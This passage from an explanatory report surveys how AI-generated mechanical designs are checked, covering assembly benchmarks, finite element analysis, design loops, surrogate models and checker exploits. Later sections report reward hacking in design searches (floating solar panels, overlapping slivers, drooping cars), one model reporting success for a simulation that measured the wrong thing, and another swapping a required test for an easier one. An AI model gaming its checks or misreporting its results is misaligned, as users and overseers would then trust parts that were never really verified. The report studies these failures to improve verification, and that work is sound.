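| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 57% | 54% | 54% | 41% | 0.31 mm | 22.64% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 19% | 10% | 13% | 2% | 2% | 0.20 mm | 4.72% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% | 18% | 5% | 1% | not measurable | 1.89% |

GPT-6 Astra passed all five checks on 61 designs, compared with 37 for GPT-5.5 and two for GPT-4o. All but one of Astra's programs ran, but more than two in five of its designs failed at least one check. The model lost about a quarter of the marks for joint types, even though the graph in its instructions named the type of each joint. A user who supplies only a sentence, without such a graph, would probably see more mistakes.

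Some of the 106 designs are single pieces with no joints, so the overall pass rate slightly overstates success at assembly. One small model, Qwen3.6-Coder, passed two designs with a score of zero for connections, presumably because those two had no joints.

The average clearance error can make a weak model look accurate because it includes only joints that the software could match and measure. A model that gets few joints right therefore has few errors in its average. MiniMax-M2.7 has the smallest average error in the table despite scoring 2% for joint types. The errors are also large for a close fit. Astra's average of 0.33 mm is more than three times the bracket's original gap.

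The function check has a different weakness, which is that an AI model judges the designs from drawings. Four people rated the outputs for 20 designs, and the best of three AI judges agreed with them fairly well (a correlation of 0.84 for whole designs). But the people also judged from pictures, so their agreement doesn't show that a chair would hold a person's weight. Nobody has built the reference designs, and *MUSE* doesn't check whether there is a workable order of assembly.

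### Testing stability during generation

*Generating Physically Stable and Buildable Brick Structures from Text* (Pun, Deng and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, presents BrickGPT, a small language model that designs toy-brick structures. The model was trained on more than 47,000 stable structures. It adds one brick at a time, in any of eight sizes, on a grid of 20 × 20 × 20 units. People and robots have built some of its designs.

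After each brick, the software makes a quick check that the size exists and that the brick stays inside the grid without hitting another. If not, the model tries again. Once the structure is complete, a slower calculation tests whether it would stand. The forces $F$ on every brick must cancel out, and so must their turning effects $\tau$:

$$\sum F=0,\qquad \sum \tau=0$$

The forces on each brick include its weight, pressure from the bricks above and below, contact with its neighbours, and the friction that holds connected bricks together. An optimiser searches for a set of forces that balances every brick with as little friction as possible. If no such set exists, or if any connection would need more than 0.98 N of friction, the structure counts as unstable. A brick scores 0.5 if the most friction it needs at any connection is 0.49 N, half of what is available.

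When a structure fails, the software deletes the first unstable brick and everything added after it. It repeats this until the remaining structure is stable, and the model continues from there. Pun and colleagues call this rollback. They compared three set-ups on 250 prompts.

| Set-up | No invalid or colliding bricks | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 37.2% | 12.8% |
| Quick check on each brick | 100% | 24.0% |
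| Quick check and rollback | 100% | 98.8% |

All of the structures in the middle row passed the collision check, but three-quarters of them would have collapsed, so training on stable examples was not enough by itself. Rollback was also quick, with a median of two rollbacks and 41 seconds per structure. For comparison, the best general 3D generators in the study produced stable structures for 75.2% of prompts after software converted their shapes into bricks.

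Pun and colleagues didn't run the full stability test after every brick because it would have taken longer and because many structures are unstable halfway through but stable when finished. This instability also meant that the robots couldn't always follow the order in which BrickGPT had generated the bricks. A separate planner reordered the steps so that the structure would stay up at each stage and withstand the robots' handling. The paper shows examples of finished builds but gives no success rate for building them. The force calculation covers only the weight of the bricks on a fixed baseplate, so a brick chair that passes the test might not support any added weight.

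Several of the same researchers later replaced the specially trained model with general-purpose ones. *BrickWright* (Pun, Dai et al., 2026) gave AI agents a catalogue of more than 17,000 parts, tools for connecting them, and a program that looks for collisions and unsupported pieces. On 512 prompts, the share of valid builds rose from 69% to 100% for GPT-6 Astra and from 9% to 100% for the much weaker GPT-6 Luna. "Valid" is a lower standard here than BrickGPT's "stable", because *BrickWright* leaves force balance and assembly order to future work.

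The BrickWright collision check shrinks every part by 0.1 mm on all sides, since real bricks grip so tightly that an exact check would report false collisions. That is reasonable for toy bricks, whose manufacturer has already worked out the fit. Applied to the bracket, the same check would accept an arm almost 0.4 mm too wide for its pocket.

### Finding an order, a path and room for tools

A design can have no overlaps and still be impossible to put together. Suppose one of the bracket's screws is in the 30 mm of the arm that goes into the pocket, and the generator has drawn a recess for the screw's head inside the block. If the screw goes in first, its head stops the arm from entering the pocket, and if the arm goes in first, the block covers the screw hole.

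Software usually looks for an assembly order by taking the finished assembly apart in simulation and then reversing the steps. Trying every order is rarely practical, since ten parts can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. *End-to-End Autonomous Generation of Human Assembly Plans* (von Arx, Schlafly and Fuge, 2026) presents a system that needs only a mesh of each part and each available tool. It removes one part at a time and accepts a step if the part has a clear path out, any tool it needs can reach it, and the remaining parts stay up with no more than two of them held in place. At each stage it keeps the four best partial orders, preferring those that rarely turn the assembly over or jump between distant parts.

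The user gets either an illustrated manual or a report of what went wrong. The report can list parts that overlap, parts that lock each other in, parts that fall before the next step, or a screw that no tool can reach. In one example, a spring was too wide for the hole in its shaft, and the system suggested widening the hole. In another, two plates fell before the rod meant to hold them was in place, and the system suggested adding a small lip to support them.

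von Arx and colleagues compared several planning methods on 200 assemblies of 5 to 30 parts. They excluded 47 that wouldn't stay up with two parts held, and every method found a complete order for 136 of the remaining 153. A failed search doesn't prove that an assembly is impossible. The simulation treats all parts as rigid, so a snap-fit, which has to bend, looks blocked, and it can't remove two parts at once. It also tolerates small overlaps, so it could produce a manual for a bracket whose arm jams.

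The new planner's assembly orders took an estimated 35% less time than those from a simpler method, though the estimate was for a robot arm rather than for people. An AI model chose between a screwdriver, a hex key and no tool for 158 furniture parts, and it was right 89% of the time, compared with 65% for always answering "no tool". The researchers switched off the tool check for the 200 assemblies because they contained almost no fasteners, so there is less evidence on tool access than on assembly order.

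Assembly instructions can be generated without such checks. *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that takes the assembly order from constraints stored with the design and leaves collisions and paths to separate tools. Asking a language model for the order is riskier, because learned planners typically lack strict geometric and physical guarantees (Ma et al., *WorkBenchMark*, 2026).

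Even a correct assembly order may be too hard for a robot to follow. In *Fabrica*, Tian, Jacob and colleagues (2025) built a two-armed system that plans an assembly from CAD files and carries it out. On seven objects with five to nine parts each, 80% of individual steps succeeded in the real world. If failures were random, eight steps in a row would succeed about 17% of the time at that rate. In practice, certain difficult steps failed repeatedly, and the robots rarely finished an object unaided. They completed 81% of attempts with one intervention and 95% with two. Small parts slipped in the grippers, and position errors built up from one step to the next. The system can also only push parts into place, so it might be able to slide the bracket's arm into the block, but a person would have to put in the screws.

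## Simulating the loads and feeding the result back

A one-line formula is enough to reject the generated bracket. When a rectangular arm sticks out from a support and carries a load at its free end, the highest bending stress is

$$\sigma=\frac{6FL}{bh^2}$$

where $F$ is the load, $L$ is its distance from the support, $b$ is the arm's width and $h$ is its thickness. With 500 N, 100 mm, 20 mm and 5 mm, the stress is 600 MPa. The brief doesn't name an alloy, so suppose it is 6061-T6, a common structural aluminium that yields, or starts to bend permanently, at about 276 MPa. The safety factor is 276/600, or 0.46, and the arm would start to yield at about 230 N, less than half its load.

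| Thickness | Stress | Safety factor | Sag at the free end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 600 MPa | 0.46 | Bends permanently |
| 8 mm | 234 MPa | 1.2 | 2.8 mm |
| 12 mm | 104 MPa | 2.6 | 0.8 mm |
| 20 mm | 37.5 MPa | 7.4 | 0.2 mm |

The 8 mm arm would hold, but with little margin if somebody leans on the shelf. The 12 mm arm has a comfortable margin. The 20 mm arm is overbuilt, with two-thirds more metal than the 12 mm one. For a safety factor between 2 and 5, the thickness has to be between about 10.4 and 16.5 mm.

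The formula assumes that all 100 mm of the arm sticks out. If 30 mm of it sits firmly in the pocket, the lever is only 70 mm long and the stress in the 5 mm arm falls to 420 MPa, which is still far too high. The formula also leaves out the screw holes. A 5 mm hole where the arm leaves the block would remove a quarter of the width there and cut the 12 mm arm's safety factor to about 2.0. The stress at the edge of the hole would be higher than the average stress used for that figure, and finite element analysis (FEA) is needed to estimate how much higher.

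### From a solid to a safety factor

Kurowski (2004), in *A closer look at Model Meshing*, describes the usual sequence. For the 12 mm arm it would go roughly as follows:

1. Simplify the geometry. The user removes details that don't affect strength, such as engraved lettering.
2. Set the material. The software needs its stiffness to work out movement, and the user needs its yield stress to judge the result.
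3. Set the supports. Here the user fixes the surfaces that the pocket holds.
4. Apply the loads, in this case 500 N downwards at the free end.
5. Mesh the part. Cubes with 2 mm sides would divide the arm, before drilling, into 3,000 elements that meet at 3,927 corner points, called nodes.
6. Solve for the movement. Each node can move in three directions, which gives 11,781 unknowns before the supports remove some. The software collects the stiffness of all the elements in a matrix $K$ and the forces in a list $f$, then finds the movements $u$ from $Ku=f$.
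7. Calculate the stress from how sharply the movement changes from one place to the next.
8. Repeat with smaller elements until the answer stops changing.

Metal at any point may be stretched in one direction and squeezed in another. The software usually combines the three principal stresses at that point, $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$, into a single number, the von Mises stress:

$$\sigma_v=\sqrt{\tfrac12\left[(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2+(\sigma_2-\sigma_3)^2+(\sigma_3-\sigma_1)^2\right]}$$

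The safety factor uses the highest value in the part.

The last step is easy to skip because the first mesh already produces a convincing coloured picture. *Mesh convergence*, from the manual for the widely used FEA program Abaqus, shows what can go wrong by analysing the same lug (a short arm with a hole in it) with four meshes.

| Mesh | Movement at the hole | Stress at the hole | Stress where the lug is attached | Relative computing time |
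|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 0.307 mm | 256 MPa | 312 MPa | 0.83 |
| Normal | 0.313 mm | 311 MPa | 365 MPa | 1.0 |
| Fine | 0.314 mm | 332 MPa | 426 MPa | 3.2 |
| Very fine | 0.315 mm | 345 MPa | 496 MPa | 13.3 |

The movement has settled by the second mesh, but the stress at the hole is still rising by 4% at the last step. Autodesk's *Mesh convergence* suggests stopping when the change is below 1% or 2%. If this lug were made of 6061-T6, the stress at the hole would be safely below yield with the coarse mesh but well above it with the very fine mesh. The extra accuracy needn't take much computing time, since refining the mesh only around the hole gave 346 MPa in about 15% of the time the very fine mesh took.

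The stress at the attachment keeps rising as the elements get smaller, because the model has a perfectly sharp inside corner there, where the theoretical stress is infinite. *The Importance of Mesh Convergence*, from NAFEMS, an association of simulation engineers, warns that even a believable stress at such a corner can be meaningless, because it depends only on the size of the elements. Modeling the small radius that the real part will have fixes this. Ansys' *Assessing stress singularity* adds that loads or supports applied at a single node cause the same problem.

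These artificial peaks usually make a sound part look weak. But a user in the habit of dismissing them may also dismiss a real one. On the bracket, the highest real stress is in the same place as the artificial peak, where the arm meets the block.

### How a weak part passes

Most false passes come from a model that is stiffer or more lightly loaded than the real part. The type of element is a common cause. The simplest solid element, a tetrahedron with four nodes, has the same stress everywhere inside it, so it is bad at representing a bending arm, which is stretched on one side and squeezed on the other. In Abaqus' *Performance of continuum and shell elements for linear analysis of bending problems*, the simple elements gave less than half the correct movement even on the finest mesh. Kurowski reports 3.5 mm for a beam that should have moved 13.65 mm. If the stress in the 5 mm bracket were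 too low by the same proportion, the simulation would give 154 MPa and a safety factor of 1.8 for an arm that can't carry half its load.

Simulated stress can be even less accurate than simulated movement. For a beam with a theoretical stress of 80,000 psi, Lee (2022), in *Expert Tips*, got 1,800 psi from two simple triangular elements and 66,850 psi from 128 of them. Using 32 more elaborate "second-order" triangles gave 81,940 psi. Kurowski advises using only second-order elements for any analysis that matters, which for tetrahedra means ten nodes instead of four.

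Mistakes in the supports or loads cause errors that refining the mesh can't fix. If the user fixes 60 mm of the arm instead of 30 mm, only 40 mm is free to bend, and the calculated stress in the 5 mm version drops from 420 to 240 MPa, just below yield. Putting the load halfway along the arm halves its leverage. Simulating the arm on edge when it will lie flat also makes it look stronger than it is.

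The 12 mm arm would bend permanently if the workshop made it from the same 6061 alloy in its soft, annealed state, which yields at only about 55 MPa. A stress check doesn't cover buckling, vibration or cracks that grow as people load and unload the shelf. According to Kurowski, even a separate buckling analysis tends to overestimate the buckling load because it leaves out the small imperfections of a real part.

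AI models can make these mistakes too. Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, asked six language models to set up a simulation of a simple metal bar whose best shape was already known. Five of the models set it up correctly in 10 of 11 sessions. The weakest, Qwen 3.5, did so in one of nine. In three of the others, it reported success with a simulation that ran but measured the wrong thing, such as one with a pulling force of zero. For their main experiment, the researchers wrote and checked the set-up themselves.

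Anyone who lets an AI tool run its own simulation should therefore ask for the supports, loads, material and mesh as well as the safety factor. Comparing the result with the beam formula can also reveal errors. If a simulation of the 5 mm arm gives 150 MPa where the formula gives 420 or 600, something is wrong with the simulation.

### The generate, simulate, revise loop

Simulation can also guide the design. An AI model generates a part, software simulates it, and the result goes back to the model as text or numbers for the next attempt. The bracket might start at 5 mm thick with a safety factor of 0.46. After feedback that this is too weak, the model tries 20 mm, and the factor rises to 7.4. The next feedback is that the bracket is too heavy, so the model tries 12 mm and gets 2.6. A model that uses the beam formula could find a suitable thickness in one step, but the loop also works on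 shapes without a formula. Each attempt has to repeat the earlier checks, since a new thickness needs a new pocket.

NAFEMS points out that a mesh fine enough for one design may be too coarse for a strengthened version, because the stiffer region carries more of the load and the stress there varies more sharply. A loop that keeps the same element size can therefore become less accurate as the design is revised.

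*Physics-in-the-Loop*, published in May 2026, tests such a loop on load-bearing parts. It uses 20 load cases, written with mechanical engineers, that each set the fixed supports, the forces and the space the part may occupy. One case is an arch bridge. Varying each case over five sizes and five levels of force gives 500 problems. The target is a safety factor between 2 and 5 with as little material as possible.

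Four AI agents share the work. A planner turns the load case into modelling steps, and a CAD engineer writes them as a CadQuery program. A geometry reviewer looks at pictures of the part and uses software to test whether it is connected and stays within its space. A structural reviewer runs the FEA and reports where the part is overstressed or needlessly heavy. The agents can read the test results but can't change them, and they have at most ten iterations to reach a valid design.

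*Physics-in-the-Loop* compares this system with a version that had no physics tools, in which the reviewers judged designs only by their appearance. With FEA feedback, 49 of 83 designs (59%) hit the target range, compared with 6 of 27 (22%) without it. The table gives the results for each model. The counts in the third column are the only whole numbers that fit the published percentages and add up to the reported 6 of 27.

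| Model | On target with FEA | On target without FEA | Outside the allowed space | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.7% | 1 of 7 | 27.7% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.3% | 1 of 4 | 85.7% | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 2 of 10 | 8.7% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.7% | 2 of 6 | 32.3% | 2.5 |

An iteration took 29 seconds on average and cost between 2 and 20 US cents. All four models have since been replaced.

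### How much the comparison shows

The difference is probably real, even though the groups are small. With samples of this size, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 41% without FEA and from 48% to 69% with it, and those ranges don't overlap. The comparison between individual models is much weaker, since one more success would double Claude Sonnet's score without FEA. The overall 59% is also hard to reconcile with the four separate rates, which average 66%.

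The FEA feedback seems to have mainly saved material. Of the 27 designs made without FEA, 21 missed the target, but 17 of those were overbuilt and only 4 were too weak. So 23 of the 27 were strong enough by the system's own measure. With FEA, the share of weak designs was zero for both Gemini models, 9% for Claude Opus and 25% for Claude Sonnet. Saving material is useful to a manufacturer, but too few designs were weak without FEA to show whether the feedback makes a shelf much less likely to collapse.

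Meeting the target also didn't make a design buildable, since a bracket that reaches a safety factor of 3 by extending into the wall behind it still won't fit. Claude Sonnet's parts extended beyond their allowed space in 85.7% of cases, and the excess material averaged 40% of that space's volume.

The same solver both guided the revisions and evaluated the results. If it underestimates stress, the loop will produce parts that are too weak and then approve them, and some designs may pass only because of its errors. The system appears to have used four-node tetrahedra, which are too stiff in bending, so underestimated stress is a real possibility in slender parts. The safety factor is also calculated from the single highest stress, which at a sharp corner depends partly on element size. Running the final designs through a different solver with a finer mesh would have checked for both problems.

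Even with these weaknesses, the loop has the practical advantage of producing a CAD program that an engineer can edit. Topology optimisation, which solves the same kind of problem, produces a mesh or a block of voxels that somebody has to redraw. The loop is slower, however. *Physics-in-the-Loop* reports 18.6 seconds for topology optimisation and 28.7 seconds for a single iteration of its own method, and the real gap is larger because most designs needed several iterations.

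### Harder tests of the same loop

Most engineering briefs are harder to meet than a single safety factor. For *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) collected 50 briefs from sources such as patents, supplier datasheets and engineering standards, and gave each a list of requirements that software can check. One brief is for the tubular frame of an off-road vehicle. The tubes must be 25.4 mm across, the stress must stay below 246.7 MPa under four different loads, the point beside the driver's helmet must move no more than 25 mm, and the frame must withstand 1.5 times the rollover load without buckling.

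None of 400 first attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 met every requirement. After one round of feedback from finite element analysis (FEA), one of 400 did. Given up to ten attempts, GPT-5.5 spent an average of 68 minutes on each brief and met all the requirements for 9 of the 50. It met an average of 60.5% of the requirements, up from 38.8% in a two-attempt run.

The successful repairs show that simulation can catch problems a visual check would miss. For a column, the model added bracing and stiffer sections. For a spacecraft panel, it kept nearly the same outside shape but corrected errors in density and mass, which no picture would have revealed. But the scores have the same weakness as before, because the same analysis produced both the feedback and the final grade.

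Starostina and colleagues had one of their designs checked independently. They asked GPT-6 Astra to redesign a magnesium stent, a tubular scaffold that holds a blood vessel open, by changing up to about 1,650 values in its CAD model. The budget was 15 simulations of about two hours each, including one of the original design. The goal was to reduce strain in the stent's 60 bends without making it narrower, heavier or much more prone to shorten as it expands. They scored the strain that only the worst tenth of the bends exceeded, because a single peak value can depend on the mesh.

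Astra lowered that score by 32%, for $19 in model fees. Rebuilding and remeshing the same design changed the score by at most about 2%, so the mesh can't account for the gain. With the same number of simulations, the industrial optimiser Tosca improved the original by 10%, though the researchers note that an expert might have got a better result with it.

The independent check used an earlier Astra design, which had scored 25% better than the original. It ran a fuller simulation, with a different magnesium alloy, that included squeezing the stent onto its balloon before expansion. In that simulation, the improvement was 14%, and the most damaged spot had 63% less damage. However, the new stent needed about 16% more force to squeeze, and some of its bends touched each other when fully squeezed. The model used during the redesign left out squeezing, so Astra had no feedback on either problem.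 The change of alloy may explain part of the drop from 25% to 14%, but it is still wise to expect a smaller gain than the one measured inside a design loop.

The researchers also tested whether Astra was using the feedback or just relying on general knowledge. They swapped the results among similar bends, so that the numbers looked plausible but belonged to the wrong bends. Astra then named 18 bends as likely to be the most strained in its next designs. Fourteen were among the worst five in the false data, and only one was among the worst five in the real data. Astra was clearly using the results, so wrong results would mislead it.

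### MechStyle and the 26% figure

A figure from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) experiment is often used to describe the whole problem, although the experiment was narrower. Gao and colleagues, for example, cite the figure as showing that only 26% of AI-modified 3D models remain structurally viable.

*MechStyle* (Faruqi, Nisser and colleagues, 2025) started with 30 popular models from Thingiverse, a website for sharing 3D-printing files, including a pen holder and a phone stand. All 30 were strong enough to begin with. An AI tool restyled each one in six ways: brick, stone, cactus, crochet, "realistic" and "green". It did this by moving points on the model's surface in 200 small steps. The researchers then simulated dropping each of the 180 results from 1.5 m onto a hard floor, and counted a model as viable if its highest stress stayed below 45.6 MPa, the yield stress of the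 common printing plastic PLA. Only 46 (25.6%) passed.

Whether a design passed depended on both the style and the object. The brick pattern raised the stress in the pen holder to four times the limit, but the phone stand passed with the same pattern because its walls were thicker. The green version of the pen holder also passed, since that style mostly changed the colour.

MechStyle simulates the object during restyling and limits changes where the stress is high. One simulation took 4.6 minutes, compared with less than 3 seconds for a restyling step, so simulating after every step would have taken 15.5 hours per object. The researchers therefore tried several rules for when to simulate and how strongly to limit changes. Across 12 combinations of these rules, the share of viable models rose to between 80.2% and 100%, with three combinations reaching 100%. The restyled objects still matched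 the requested style about as well as before, according to an automatic measure.

The improvement is large, but Faruqi and colleagues used the same drop simulation to give feedback and to grade the results. Although they printed some examples, all the viability figures come from simulation. They acknowledge that the printing method and settings also affect strength, and that a drop test doesn't represent every use. For example, a bracket could survive a fall from a workbench but fold under a 500 N load.

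The 26% is therefore the share of objects that stayed strong enough in one test after one decorating tool restyled them, and it doesn't apply to AI-generated parts in general. It does support the narrower conclusion that restyling the surface of a sound object can easily make it too weak. MIT News describes a later system from the same laboratory, PhysiOpt, which tests generated objects such as cups and bookends in simulation and adjusts their shapes slightly to make them stronger.

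### Surrogate models

At 4.6 minutes per simulation, checking a thousand designs one after another takes more than three days. A surrogate model trained on completed simulations can estimate the result for a new design, often in a fraction of a second. This saves time overall only if there are enough new designs to make up for the time spent running the training simulations.

A surrogate can be accurate and still dangerous. Suppose someone calculates the bracket's stress with arms 10, 12 and 14 mm thick (150, 104 and 77 MPa) and fits a quadratic through the three points.

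| Thickness | Stress from the curve | Stress from the beam formula | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 mm | 125 MPa | 124 MPa | 0.7% too high |
| 13 mm | 88 MPa | 89 MPa | 0.8% too low |
| 8 mm | 214 MPa | 234 MPa | 9% too low |
| 7 mm | 253 MPa | 306 MPa | 17% too low |
| 5 mm | 344 MPa | 600 MPa | 43% too low |

The curve is accurate to within 1% between the known points. At 7 mm, it predicts a stress below the yield point of 276 MPa, but the arm would actually bend permanently. The three training points don't show how steeply the stress rises in thinner arms. The curve is even less reliable for new kinds of features, because its only input is thickness. It predicts the same stress whether or not there is a screw hole at the support.

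Developers usually measure a surrogate's error on designs that they kept out of its training. A common measure is the average percentage error:

$$\text{error}=\frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\hat\sigma_i-\sigma_i|}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the simulated stress for design $i$ and $\hat\sigma_i$ is the surrogate's estimate. If the test designs come from the same family as the training designs, as the 11 mm and 13 mm arms do, the result is weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar shapes. A better test withholds whole families from training. Averages can also hide the most important error, because a surrogate may predict the stress very well across most of a part but miss the peak beside a hole, which sets the safety factor.

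Some surrogates estimate their own uncertainty. A Gaussian process predicts a new design $x$ from the simulated designs most similar to it, and the variance of its prediction is

$$s^2(x)=k(x,x)-k(x)^{\top}K^{-1}k(x)$$

where $k(x)$ lists how similar $x$ is to each simulated design and $K$ holds the similarities among those designs. If $x$ resembles none of them, $k(x)$ is close to zero, nothing gets subtracted, and the uncertainty is at its maximum. This is a useful warning, but it depends on a sensible measure of similarity. If that measure doesn't include holes, an arm with a badly placed hole will look familiar.

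Starostina and colleagues used Gaussian processes on a smaller problem, a single bend of a stent described by four values. The method simulated four designs, then used its predictions to choose eight more. In the later steps, its predictions of peak strain were off by 2% to 9% of the original design's value. The best designs from five runs reduced the strain by 8.6% to 15.4%, with a median of 10.2%. The prediction error could therefore be almost as large as the typical improvement, so the method had to simulate each design it chose before counting it as better.

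The same approach wouldn't have worked on the whole stent, because a surrogate would have had only 15 simulations to learn from and about 1,650 values to choose. Astra managed with so few simulations because it could draw on general knowledge of how metal bends and because it gave whole groups of bends the same shape.

Sellers tend to describe surrogates more confidently. SimScale, a simulation software company, promises "comparable accuracy, zero wait time" once a model has learned from enough simulations. Before relying on such a model for the bracket, a buyer should ask how large its error in peak stress is and whether the test parts included thin arms with holes near the support.

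## Guarding against designs that exploit the checker

Every check described so far can pass a bad design. As with the manufacturability classifier for machined blocks, these errors matter most when few candidates are sound. Suppose an AI tool generates 1,000 brackets, of which 50 are sound, and a simulation correctly judges 95% of the sound brackets and 95% of the 950 unsound ones. On average, it passes 47.5 sound brackets and 47.5 unsound ones, so half of the approved brackets are unsound.

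More generally, if a share $p$ of the candidates is sound, and the check passes a share $s$ of the sound ones and $f$ of the unsound ones, the sound share of the approved designs is

$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}$$

This assumes that the check does not influence the generator's designs. A generator that revises its designs to raise their scores will tend to produce more of whatever the check gets wrong, which raises $f$. If $f$ rose from 5% to 50%, only 9% of the approved brackets would be sound. Researchers call this reward hacking. It requires no intent to deceive, because an error in the check can raise a score just as a stronger arm can. *ConCAD* (2026), for instance, warns that rewarding a CAD generator only for programs that run can push it towards trivial shapes such as a cube, which is a valid solid.

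Picking the highest-scoring design adds another bias. Suppose every candidate has a 9 mm arm with a true safety factor of 1.5, and a surrogate model estimates that factor with random errors of standard deviation 0.2.

| Brackets compared | Highest estimated safety factor, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.15 |

Someone who needs a factor of 2 would almost certainly accept the best-scoring of the 1,000, even though it is no stronger than the others. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

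The problem is older than language models. Researchers who evolved designs in simulation had long swapped stories about it. In one, virtual creatures rewarded for speed grew into tall towers that fell over. Lehman and colleagues collected many of these stories in 2020. A sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), gives 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour from across machine learning, many about exploited loopholes. These accounts show that the problem isn't limited to one method, but anecdotes can't show how common it is.

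### The solar panels that floated

*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026) describes in unusual detail an attempt to design a solar structure that collects more energy from a given area of roof than a flat panel does. At 7 a.m. on midsummer's day in Boston, the sun is about 20° above the horizon, and a flat panel catches about a third of the direct light. Panels at other angles can catch more, but they shade each other.

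The researchers started from the code of a 2012 study, whose designs included an open-topped cube. Google's coding agent, Antigravity, reproduced the study's results and found several small errors in the optics, which the researchers corrected. A second system, ERA, then searched for better shapes. In ERA, a language model reads a program that generates a shape, looks at how the shape performed and writes a modified version. The score was the energy the structure would collect on 21 June. A simulator calculated this by working out the sun's position every six minutes, dividing each panel into small cells, and tracing a ray from the centre of each cell towards the sun to check whether another panel blocked it. The simulator also followed one reflection.

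The first search found structures about four times as productive as a flat panel. Some of their panels hung in mid-air, about 10 m up, so that light could pass underneath. The simulator modelled light but not gravity, so the score didn't penalize this. Antigravity, working with a human expert who directed the search, identified the fault and proposed a connectivity test. The test starts from the triangles that touch the ground, moves to every triangle that shares a corner with them, and repeats this until it can reach no more. If any triangles remain unreached, the structure receives a heavy penalty. A panel attached at a single corner still passes, so the test excludes floating panels but can still accept a structure that would collapse.

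With that fixed, the next search also produced high scores, this time from slivers less than a millimetre across and from overlapping stacks of panels. The simulator checked for shadows only along separate rays and with limited numerical precision, so it missed some of these obstacles, and several panels could collect the same sunlight. The researchers found the fault when they looked more closely at the results, and they added penalties for overlaps. They don't report how high the false scores were. The search also placed panels outside the permitted box, where they could escape the shadows. Any such design now scores zero.

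The table shows the results after these changes.

| Structure | Panel area (flat panel = 1) | Energy in one day | Compared with flat panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1,012 mWh | 1.00 |
| Tilted Sawtooth | up to 3 | 1,838 mWh | 1.82 |
| High Table | up to 3 | 2,012 mWh | 1.99 |
| Open Cube, from 2012 | 5 | 2,265 mWh | 2.24 |
| Cavity Fin | up to 5 | 2,331 mWh | 2.30 |
| Tilted Waffle | up to 20 | 2,314 mWh | 2.29 |

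The largest advantage over a flat panel fell from about 4 times to 2.3 times, although the early search may have had a different limit on panel area. With the same panel area as the human-designed cube, the gain was only 2.9%. The High Table is arguably more useful, since it collects 89% of the cube's energy with 40% less panel area.

The 2.9% is also the least trustworthy figure. The patched simulator both guided the search and produced the final scores, and Brenner and colleagues report no check with a second simulator or a physical model. An unnoticed exploit could easily account for a difference of about 3%. The ratios are more reliable than the absolute energies, because a few milliwatt-hours per minute would be plausible for a model a few centimetres across, but not for the 20 m box the paper describes.

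### Wings and cars outside the data

Surrogate models are less accurate on unfamiliar designs, which gives a search even more errors to exploit. *WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when an optimiser relies on a surrogate to design aircraft wings, each with 38 adjustable values. The surrogate could estimate a wing's lift-to-drag ratio in about a second, while a full airflow simulation took 30.4 processor-core hours on average. The simplest method made 4,096 surrogate estimates, then simulated the 32 wings with the best predictions. A second method used the simulation results to choose which of its existing candidates to simulate next. A third used them to adjust which new wings it proposed.

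| Use of simulation results | Usable results, low load | Normal load | High load |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 26% | 37% |
| Choose among existing wings | 0% | 27% | 35% |
| Change the wings proposed | 4% | 77% | 77% |

Most of the designs the surrogate ranked highest never produced a result, because the software couldn't mesh them or the airflow calculation failed. Ordinary wings rarely failed to mesh. Of 1,000 that had previously been simulated successfully, 999 meshed again. Re-ranking the same candidates didn't help, presumably because they shared the same faults.

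A failed simulation doesn't prove that a wing is physically impossible. The surrogate's picks were good when they worked, and the few that worked at normal and high load were slightly better than the third method's wings. But a user who commissions one wing needs a result. After 32 simulations at normal load, the simplest method had a valid wing to recommend in only four of ten runs, while the third method had one in all ten.

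In *ShapeBench*, Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues (2026) used several optimisers to reduce a car's drag as predicted by a surrogate. Every optimiser produced cars with very low predicted drag and rear ends that drooped towards the road. The researchers think the optimisers probably exploited the surrogate, but they couldn't measure its error because they had no airflow simulator for the cars. *HFORD* (2026), which deals with components on computer chips, uses the term "optimization illusion" for cases where an accurate surrogate predicts that a design meets its target but the full solver finds that it doesn't.

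### What a better simulator would fix

Better simulators would eliminate some of these exploits, but not all. The slivers and stacked panels benefited from errors in how the code sampled the geometry, and finer sampling with better precision should remove that benefit. An airflow simulator would correct the surrogate's drag estimates for the cars.

The floating panels, by contrast, would have scored just as well with perfect optics, because the model lacked the physics that ruled them out. The panels outside the box broke a rule that the scoring didn't enforce, which is neither a code error nor missing physics. Fazliani and colleagues suggest adding a minimum ground clearance because the drooping cars need one as well as a better drag estimate. Similarly, even a flawless stress simulation would favour a shelf bracket without screw holes, because holes weaken the arm.

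An accurate simulator also helps only with the tests that someone runs. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Actually Work?*, asked AI agents to design 46 kinds of mechanism and let some of them choose their own tests. GPT-6 Astra simulated the timekeeping parts of an alarm clock for ten minutes and tested the striker separately, but never tested the whole sequence of setting, triggering and stopping the alarm. In the finished clock, the hour wheel collided with the alarm lever. Another model, Grok, had trouble simulating a ratchet screwdriver under load, so it replaced that test with a short one that left out the main requirements.

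When the researchers fixed the required tests in advance and returned detailed results, Astra's successes rose from 8 to 22 of the 46 mechanisms and Grok's from 10 to 19. The fixed tests don't explain all of the increase. When the researchers used the same tests but returned only a pass or fail, Grok succeeded on 8 mechanisms and Astra on none, partly because Astra stopped some runs early.

### Defences and what they cost

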